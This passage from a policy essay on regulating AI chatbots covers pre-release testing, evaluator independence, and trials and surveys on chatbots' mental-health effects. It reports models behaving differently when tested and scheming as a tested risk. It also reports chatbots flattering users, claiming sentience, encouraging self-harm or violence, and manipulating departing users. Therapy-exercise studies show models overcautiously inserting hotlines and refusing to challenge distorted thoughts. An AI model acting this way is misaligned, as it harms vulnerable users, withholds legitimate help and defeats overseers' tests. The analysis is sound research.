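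Suhas and colleagues tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient with post-traumatic stress deliberately relives a memory and stays with the distress until it subsides. They also tested them on 146 exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a patient learns to challenge distorted thoughts, and made 29 of these more severe. A panel of three AI judges scored the answers. The models got nearly perfect scores for acknowledging the patient's feelings, about 0.91 to 1.00. But in the most severe exposure scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 on therapeutic appropriateness, and two scored zero for following the treatment protocol.

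The models failed by being cautious. They calmed patients during an exercise that depends on distress, offered false reassurance, inserted crisis hotlines, and refused to challenge distorted thoughts that mentioned self-harm. In the cognitive exercises, one model's task completion fell from 92% to 71% as cases became more severe. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be generally agreeable and careful.

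The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows, since it involved no patients and relied on AI judges. Most people who confide in ChatGPT are not doing exposure therapy, and a calming answer with a hotline number may be the right one for them. Still, the results should worry anyone setting a pass mark for chatbots. If a regulator counted how often a chatbot offered crisis resources, companies would train chatbots to offer them, which is the behavior that ruined these exercises.

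Suhas and colleagues nonetheless want more testing before release. They argue that no AI mental health system should go into use until it has passed tests in all five of these areas: following the therapy's protocol, avoiding invented clinical claims, staying consistent over a conversation, responding safely to crises, and working equally well for different groups. That is a reasonable demand for a product sold as therapy. ChatGPT would be harder to judge, because the same words can come from a patient doing homework for a therapist or from someone in immediate danger.

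### Test scores and dangerous abilities

For catastrophic risks, evaluators test what a model could help someone do. These tests are most informative when the task closely resembles the harmful act. Finding flaws in real software is a good example, because attackers must do this too. Anthropic's own work with Claude Mythos Preview indicated that the model was unusually good at finding them, and Project Glasswing soon confirmed this.

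Biology tests are less realistic, because answering written questions about viruses is very different from growing one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

The trial is good evidence that a high score on written biology tests does not prove a model can turn a beginner into a capable laboratory worker. It is weaker evidence that current models are safe, because the models it tested are now well over a year old, a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same advice. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also describes a gap between how models perform in tests and in real use.

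Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026).

Evaluators are also running out of tests that are hard enough. Many frontier models now do so well on routine cyber tests that the scores hardly distinguish them, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder test that would require the model to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 flaws for a test would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million.

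Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model breaks into a well-defended network, it clearly has the ability to do so. If it fails, the tester may have given it poor tools or too little time. A system of if-then commitments can use evidence of danger, because a demonstrated ability triggers the next rule, but a certificate of safety depends on a model's failure to show dangerous abilities. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, said in its early thinking on outside evaluators that the science of testing was too young to certify that a system is safe.

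A regulator could avoid that problem by certifying less, for example that a competent team with full access tried for six weeks and could not get the model to do certain things. That certification would be useful, but someone has to supply the team and the access.

### Days instead of weeks

Companies currently decide how much access outsiders get. Axios reported that some testers now have days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and it limits how many requests they can send. To run 300,000 conversations in three days, a tester would need to complete about 70 a minute around the clock, which a shared connection might well not allow.

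Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said. An approval law would help more than any promise, because a company that needed a certificate would have to give the evaluator enough time and access to issue one. But without a deadline, the evaluator could take too long.

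In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The forum is an association of evaluation organizations. The letter sets out five conditions:

1. The evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
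2. Each company admits several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. The evaluators can publish their methods and findings and speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security and privacy.
4. The company cannot punish them for an unflattering result, and their funding continues if they produce one.
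5. They get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, with exceptions to protect data about customers.

The fifth condition would most improve tests of everyday harm. A senior employee can look up how often an earlier version failed in use, which outsiders usually have to guess. But the exception for customers' data could exclude the conversations that an evaluator of a companion chatbot needs to see. A law for consumer chatbots would need to let evaluators read these conversations with the names removed.

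Outside testers' access also has to cover the right risks. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside testing: independent evaluations of important risks, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on real tasks from their fields. Its examples of important risks are biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers do not share). Those are sensible choices for a frontier model, but a parent could not learn from tests of them whether ChatGPT is safe for a lonely child.

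### Who chooses and pays the testers

California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. An article in Tech Policy Press reports that many assessment organizations are small, so losing one AI company as a client could threaten their survival.

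Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organizations as closely tied to the industry through donors and former employees. His second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the forum's standard, AEF-1, for loopholes. Its checklist covers whether any evaluator currently works for the company being evaluated, but not whether an evaluator left a job there last month or has a job offer from it now. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

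Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are hard to dismiss. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic for METR in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the team still correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. In another case, a researcher advised OpenAI on persuasion and later co-wrote an outside report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. OpenAI credits the same researcher as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card.

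None of these examples shows that anyone changed a finding. Few people can do this work, and many of them learned it inside an AI company, so a rule excluding everyone with a recent connection to one might leave a regulator with hardly any evaluators. Still, a ban on negotiating for a job with a company while evaluating it would have almost no downside.

A less obvious conflict of interest arises when a rival AI company owns part of the evaluator. The evaluator might then be too harsh, which could delay the product's release under an approval rule. OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue as an assessor.

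Having someone other than the company choose the evaluator would deal with much of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and help fund their work with industry fees. The Future of Life Institute's draft would similarly have a state assign and pay the evaluator. The federation prefers private auditors under government oversight to a testing agency because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. But its fee system is optional, and the companies that most need a strict auditor may be the least likely to join.

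Even an honest evaluator can test the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A chatbot law could fail in the same way if auditors checked that a crisis policy existed without testing it.

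There may also be too few evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that the checking of AI systems was fragmented and largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, lists skills, quality and access to information among the assurance market's problems. Demand for evaluators is about to grow because Adam's Law and a new Illinois law require audits.

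The Future of Life Institute's draft would create a lot of work for evaluators. If each of OpenAI's seven or more changes to ChatGPT's everyday model or its instructions between January and October 2026 had needed a three-week evaluation, one team would have spent at least 21 weeks on that model alone. If a state had 500 chatbots, each needing an annual evaluation and three more for updates, it would need 2,000 evaluations a year. One team can do about 17 three-week evaluations in a year, so the state would need almost 120 teams, or nearly 600 people at five per team. States could reduce the work by sharing results, and evaluators could reuse automated tests for small changes. Without such measures, evaluators would either delay releases or stop examining chatbots closely.

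### Checking the tests against real use

Researchers could find out whether tests before release predict what chatbots do afterwards. In one case, in August 2026, OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm suggested a problem with GPT-5.6 Sol that a live trial of the model did not find. Either the simulations gave a false alarm or the trial missed something, and one case cannot show which is more common.

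A proper check would cover many releases:

1. Before each one, an independent evaluator tests the old and new versions, predicts which will produce more harmful replies, and lodges the prediction with an agency.
2. The company gives the new version to a random group of users and keeps another group on the old one.
3. Reviewers grade conversations from both groups with the names removed, without knowing the prediction or which version wrote the replies.
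4. After 20 releases, the agency counts how often the evaluator was right.

If the test were worthless, the evaluator would be right about half the time and would have about a 2% chance of making 15 or more correct predictions out of 20. A score that high would be strong evidence for the test if the reviewers had caught most of the harmful replies. A score near 10 would mean that an approval rule based on the test delayed products for little benefit.

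Companies would have to take part, because no one else could collect enough conversations. Suppose the old version gives a harmful reply in 1 conversation out of 100,000 and the new one does so twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, reviewers would need about 2.4 million conversations with each version. A product with a billion conversations a week could collect both sets in a little over three days from 1% of its traffic. AI judges would do most of the grading, and clinicians would check a sample of both the conversations the judges had passed and those they had flagged.

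The trial itself would do some harm. In this example, users of the new version would receive about 24 more harmful replies than if they had stayed on the old one. That is hard to justify for a version that nobody would otherwise release, but much easier when the company is about to give it to everyone anyway, as OpenAI was in August.

Nobody can run such a trial for biological weapons. The nearest substitute is to repeat the laboratory experiment of Hong and colleagues with each new generation of models, using harmless tasks, and compare the novices' success with the models' scores on written tests. If the two rose together, regulators could rely on the written tests, which are far quicker. If the scores kept rising but the novices did no better, a high score alone would be a poor reason to block a release.

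## What is known about harms and benefits to users

Even a perfect test before release would not show how much harm chatbots already do, or whether that harm is serious enough to require companies to prove their products safe. The evidence consists of a few large trials, almost all with adults, and many more surveys and case reports.

Many people confide in chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites representative surveys in which 24% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for social companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of adults in Britain had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of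 these British users had gone to general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% of adults had used AI designed for companionship. A law that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most of this use.

### A month of daily conversations

Kirk and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, also ran the largest trial. They adjusted the internal activations of an open-weight model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and one kind of topic, emotional or political. The participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

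In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Attachment to the warm versions, however, grew. Their users reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future.

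None of this affected their health much. Warm and cold versions led to the same emotional health on average, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month slightly worse off than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional-topics group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the model only once, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than being harmed. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to those two groups.

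Kirk and colleagues' most worrying finding is that some people came to want the AI more while liking it less. Combining a warm model with emotional topics produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 11 people. They call it a signal of dependency, which seems a strong word for trends in questionnaire answers over four weeks. The claim would be more convincing if the same people were still using the chatbot compulsively six months later.

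The better-known trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels on these measures.

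But the participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain that. Comparisons between the assigned groups are more reliable and show small effects in mixed directions. For instance, personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

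*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same 981 people, is more relevant to Bernstein's fear that chatbots displace human relationships. It reports that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans toward AI for discussing personal matters, but only when the conversations became personal. In the researchers' own experiments, even a five-minute chat made people more willing to choose AI again, including people who had asked for a human. These are stated preferences, and people who would rather discuss personal matters with a chatbot may still see just as many friends.

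Smaller trials of companion chatbots found little lasting effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games among 183 participants for 21 days and detected no difference in loneliness or social health. A trial of that size would miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, so a modest harm or benefit remains possible. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), chatbot users felt less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days, but they rated their loneliness right after chatting. Kirk and colleagues also found that mood improved after conversations with the warm models, but this effect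 faded over the month.

### Flattery and advice

Researchers can measure some effects of a chatbot after a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 people, one exchange with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that model again.

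The experiments are good evidence of cause, because the experimenters decided who received flattery. Users' preference for the product that misleads them also supports Bernstein's argument that the market will not correct the fault. The harm is less certain, because the experiments measured what people intended to do, and someone who feels vindicated at first may apologize later.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which participants reported following advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with AI. It also cites a study in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so people do not accept everything it says.

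### Chatbots built to help

Trials of therapy chatbots give the best evidence of benefit. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health, describes a month-long trial in 2025 in which Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 patients who had depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among those who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list. This is a weak comparison, however, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and some of the difference may come from the attention and hope that any treatment brings.

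Pooled trials show more modest benefits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants, and finds an average improvement of 0.40 standard deviations, which means the typical user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the control group. Across eight studies of anxiety, the effect was almost zero.

A small trial suggests that ordinary ChatGPT may do as well as a specialized therapy app. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to the app, ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, the app improved scores by 0.47 standard deviations compared with nothing, and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on a second depression scale, anxiety or well-being.

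The ChatGPT result had a p-value of 0.02, but Kuta and colleagues compared four outcomes and did not correct this comparison for that. With a standard correction, the result would no longer be statistically significant. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the trial gives little information about the people critics worry about most. The trial ended before OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, and ChatGPT has changed many times since.

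Some of this research comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave 486 students either a well-being app called Flourish or a place on a waiting list. After six weeks, the app's users reported better moods, by 0.33 standard deviations, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. The app also encourages students to connect with other people, for example by suggesting that they compliment someone, so the results are weak evidence about companion chatbots designed to keep users chatting. The evidence for Ash, a therapy app, is weaker because Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational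 AI*, tracked its users for only four weeks and had no comparison group.

### Following users over time

Trials last weeks, while people may use a chatbot for years. Surveys can cover longer periods and more people, but users differ from non-users in ways that have nothing to do with chatbots.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than everyone else. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not. The researchers stress that depression may lead people to use AI, rather than the other way around.

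*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), by the same team, used repeated surveys to imitate a randomized trial, adjusting the data so that frequent and infrequent users resembled each other at the start. It did not find that frequent users became more depressed than others. Their scores on a 27-point depression scale changed by 0.18 points less than other people's, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. This fits the idea that any link between AI use and depression arises more because depressed people turn to AI than because AI makes people depressed. But only 16.3% of the original 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up. If people who became depressed were less likely to return, the survey would have undercounted them. The survey also covered AI of every kind, so using a chatbot daily as a confidant counted the same as using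 a spreadsheet assistant daily.

Heavy users are the main concern. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion to the MIT and OpenAI trial, drew on more than 3 million conversations. According to a summary by Perlis and colleagues, some people who used ChatGPT for prolonged periods each day showed signs of dependence and reduced social engagement, while briefer use was associated with better well-being.

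*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who did had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person, as Bernstein would predict. But heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The association ran through use at the time of the follow-up survey, which also measured well-being and time with people. The same results could therefore appear if people turned to chatbots after losing a friend during the year.

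### Delusions and psychiatric crises

Rare harms, even severe ones, hardly change an average, so researchers also study individual cases. Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs, totaling 391,562 messages, of 19 people whose use of chatbots had apparently harmed them psychologically. Some participants came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking.

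In the logs, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% of them the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time. In a small number of cases, they encouraged self-harm. One person died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

An AI model labeled the messages, and it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another. The larger limitation is that Moore and colleagues chose people who had already come to harm. If chatbots also flatter unharmed users in 80% of messages, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people became deluded. To find out whether chatbots do this, researchers would have to apply the same labels to the logs of equally heavy users who stayed well.

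Psychiatric records avoid some of this selection because patients do not have to volunteer. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the records of roughly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, according to Futurism. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences, most often delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. That is about one patient in 1,400. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, thinks there are many more cases, because the search could find only those that a clinician had written down. His team told Healthcare in Europe that the study does not document a direct causal link, and that some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them.

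News reports are the least reliable guide to how common such cases are. In a review of media coverage that its researchers described in Stuff (2026), suicide accounted for more than half of the reported cases whose severity was clear. The researchers warned that this reflects what journalists report, not how often each outcome occurs.

### A million suicidal users and no comparison group

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October rate still held, about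 1.35 million people a week would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

This alarming number does not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, because people already thinking about suicide talk to whoever is available. A crisis hotline would record a far higher percentage. In a 2024 survey of US college students that Cachia and colleagues cite, 11% had considered suicide in the past year.

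The estimate is also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide, a detector that catches 800 of them but mistakenly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag about 1,800 people, more than half of them wrongly. OpenAI adds that its future figures may not be comparable with this one because its methods will change. A fall from 0.15% to 0.10% might therefore mean that fewer people are in danger, or only that the definition has become stricter.

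To learn whether ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who do not use it. They would also need an outcome they could measure in both groups, such as questionnaire answers or hospital records, because non-users have no ChatGPT conversations to count. The cleanest test would be to ask a random half of willing heavy users to stop for some months.

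Such a trial would need a very large number of people to detect an effect on suicide attempts. Suppose that 5 people in 1,000 attempt suicide in a year without chatbots and that chatbots raise this to 6. Researchers would need to follow about 86,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kirk and colleagues' main trial had 2,028 people in total. A trial could measure suicidal thoughts instead, which are more common, but most people who have them never attempt suicide.

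It is also unclear whether chatbots prevent suicide. In a survey of students who used Replika, a companion app, 3% said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These students were much lonelier than comparable students, so many of them may have been at risk. But suicidal thoughts often pass, and nobody knows how many of those who credited the app would have recovered without it. Anyone who accepts their accounts should also take seriously the accounts of people who told Moore and colleagues that a chatbot had hurt them.

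### Children and teenagers

Surveys disagree about how many teenagers confide in chatbots, partly because they ask different questions. The Pew Research Center found that 12% of US teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that almost one in five adolescents had used them for that purpose. The broadest survey, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. English adolescents seem much less likely to turn to chatbots for mental health support. Nearly 3% had done so, according to *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026).

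In England, use was markedly higher among marginalized and vulnerable young people, but most seemed to use AI in addition to other help. *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health* (Moen, 2026), a guide for parents from an app maker, cites a more worrying American survey, in which 63.3% of the 12-to-21-year-olds who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice told no one. Some of them would otherwise have talked to a parent and may have missed out on real help as a result. Others would have talked to nobody, so the chatbot may have been the only help they got.

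Hardly any trials have tested how chatbots affect minors. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were 40 years old on average. Kirk, Kuta and Perlis all studied adults, and Cachia's youngest participants were college students. Kuta and colleagues note that a 2025 meta-analysis of mental health chatbots for young people included only three studies of generative AI.

Results from adults may not apply to teenagers. Even among adults, Perlis and colleagues' cross-sectional survey linked AI use to depression in people aged 25 to 64 but not in those aged 18 to 24. Fourteen-year-olds are still learning how to make friends and disagree with them, so a month of chatbot use that does a 40-year-old no harm could plausibly affect them more, though no trial has shown this.

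Few ethics boards would let researchers assign a lonely child to an AI companion, but boards might allow a trial that offers existing users a time limit or a less flattering bot. Researchers can also study the effects of companies' own decisions. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, 17-year-old users lost access while 18-year-olds kept it. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so researchers could compare their sleep, moods and friendships over the following months. Teenagers who lied about their age would make any effect harder to detect, and the company would have to help find participants.

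### Who has to prove what

Perlis and colleagues' emulated trial shows how the burden of proof can decide whether a product can be sold. The confidence interval for the average change on the 27-point depression scale runs from a fall of 0.94 to a rise of 0.59. Suppose the law defined an average rise of more than half a point as unacceptable. If the company had to rule out such a rise, it would narrowly fail, because 0.59 is over the limit, and the product would stay off the market. If the government had to prove such a rise instead, the product would stay on sale, because the data are also compatible with no change or an improvement.

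Better data would settle some of these cases. If four times as many people had returned for the follow-up and the estimate had stayed the same, the interval would have run from about −0.56 to 0.20, and the company would have passed. The evidence is already moderately reassuring about the average adult who uses a general assistant, and a legislature would have trouble defending a presumption of harm. The evidence is less reassuring about people prone to delusions, who are too few to affect an average.

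Researchers have no comparable interval for minors, so policy depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Legislators who want companies to prove safety can cite the lack of trials to restrict companion chatbots until someone runs them, while those who want proof of harm can cite it to order monitoring instead. Requiring proof of safety seems easier to defend for companion chatbots, because no good trial has found a lasting benefit that teenagers would lose in the meantime. It is harder to defend for ChatGPT, which teenagers also use for homework and which may be the only place where some of them ask for help.

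It is wrong for a chatbot to encourage a user to attempt suicide, whether or not researchers can measure the effect on the national suicide rate. It is also wrong for companion apps to manipulate users who try to say goodbye, a practice that De Freitas and colleagues documented in 2025. A legislature could ban both now and require evaluators to test for them, without first deciding whether chatbots make people lonely.

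The burden of proof also affects who pays for the missing research. If companies needed approval before release, they would have to fund trials with teenagers or stay out of that market. Under staged regulation, they would have to fund such trials only if the law explicitly required them.

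## When waiting for a test is worth the delay

If a company has to prove its chatbot is safe before release, users go without it in the meantime. Opponents of approval argue that similar delays in medicine have led to deaths. Supporters answer that some harms are permanent. Each side may be right about some products, and a short formula helps identify which ones.

### A rule for one product

Waiting for a test is worthwhile when

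p × d × L > (1 − p) × B × T

where

- p is the chance that the product is harmful;
- d is the chance that the test catches the harm;
- L is the loss that withdrawing the product later would not undo, including injuries before anyone notices the fault;
- B is the benefit that a safe product would give in a year, beyond what people get from products they already have;
- T is the delay in years.

The left side is the expected loss that the test prevents. The right side is the expected benefit that people miss because a safe product arrives late. L and B must be in the same unit, such as dollars or years of healthy life.

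Suppose that p is 0.1 and B is 100. Waiting a year for a perfect test forgoes 0.9 × 100 × 1 = 90 in benefits, so the test is worth the delay only if 0.1 × L is more than 90, that is, if L exceeds 900.

| Test | d | T | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, one year | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| Imperfect, one year | 0.6 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Imperfect, 30 days | 0.6 | 30/365 | about 123 |

These thresholds are easier to judge as multiples of B. The perfect test is worth the delay if the permanent loss is greater than nine years of the product's benefits. The 30-day review is worth it if the loss is greater than about 15 months of benefits.

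A slow test should also be better than a quick one, which is a harder standard to meet. Replacing the 30-day review with the perfect one-year test would catch the 40% of harmful products that the review misses, but people would miss out on about 83 more in benefits. That is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 2,065. When L is between 123 and 2,065, the quick, imperfect review is best.

The rule leaves out several factors, most of which count against waiting. Tests cost money. A flawed product may still help many people before it is withdrawn. Developers and regulators also learn about harms from seeing a product used, and a delay postpones that learning. Tests also sometimes reject safe products. If the 30-day review wrongly rejected 5% of safe products, and each rejection deprived users of a year's benefits, the threshold would rise from 123 to about 198. But a company that expects a serious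 test may build a safer product, which would lower p.

### A companion app and a model that can hack

For a new companion chatbot, B is probably small, because many such apps already exist and no good trial has found a lasting benefit for teenagers. Suppose a 30-day review catches 80% of failures such as encouraging self-harm. With p still at 0.1, the review is worth the delay if the permanent loss outweighs about 11 months of the app's benefits, as a few preventable deaths easily would.

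The same 30 days would reveal very little about whether the app makes teenagers lose friends. If d were 0.02 for that harm, L would have to be worth 37 years of benefits to justify the delay. A longer test would help only if it raised d substantially, and studies that could do that take years. So the rule supports delaying companion apps for a short test of their guardrails, but barely supports delaying them for a short test of displacement.

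A delay is harder to justify for repairs. An update that makes a popular chatbot safer might have a p of 0.01 and a high B. Even if the review caught 60% of harmful updates, L would have to exceed almost 14 years of the update's benefits to justify a 30-day wait.

For a model that can break into well-defended networks, the developer's own tests may already have shown the danger. If p is 0.5, a 30-day review that catches 60% of the harm is worth the delay if L is more than about seven weeks of benefits. B is large because the model can also find flaws for defenders, but defenders don't have to wait for the public release. During Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners used the model while the public waited, so society kept much of the benefit. The delay also allowed time for repairs, which the formula leaves out. There would have been less time if a rival had released a similar model the next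 week.

The rule is hard to apply to catastrophes because L can be large enough to outweigh everything else. If L is worth 10,000 years of a product's benefits, the 30-day review is worth the delay at any p above roughly 1 in 73,000. People who worry about catastrophe will see that as a good reason to test every frontier model. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust probabilities of catastrophe, would answer that this bases policy on a guess. Their objection is reasonable when the probabilities are very small, but it is weaker once a model has demonstrated the dangerous ability.

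### If time alone brings knowledge

The formula treats a release as a single decision. Economists have built fuller models in which society learns as it goes, and they disagree about the best speed mainly because they assume different ways of learning.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for going slowly. In its model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

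A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output is larger than

μ × λ × η × the loss if it gets stuck

Here μ is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 0.05 and η is one half, so μ would fall to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. The best policy starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and reaches the last ones after about 40 years.

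That figure assumes that output from the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster progress calls for slower adoption. Rapid growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay matters less.

The result depends on the assumption that knowledge arrives at the same pace however few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity. They argue that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread, but acknowledge that early use might speed up learning. Supporters of approval would accept the assumption for dangers that laboratories can study, such as cyberattacks. But they should not rely on the 40-year figure, because its inputs are rough guesses and the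 model describes how a technology spreads through an economy, without including an agency that tests individual products.

Under what the paper calls a regulatory sandbox, sectors with low potential damage may adopt the technology freely, while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. In the model, some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation, because companies bear only part of the damage they cause. A ban on companion chatbots for minors but not adults works similarly. But such a ban is worthwhile only if somebody studies the risk to minors in the meantime, since a decade without apparent harm to adults would not prove much about fourteen-year-olds.

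### If people learn from use

The economist Joshua Gans replied by changing the assumption about learning. His model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) has two periods. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted the product, so there is no chance of discovering one if nobody uses it.

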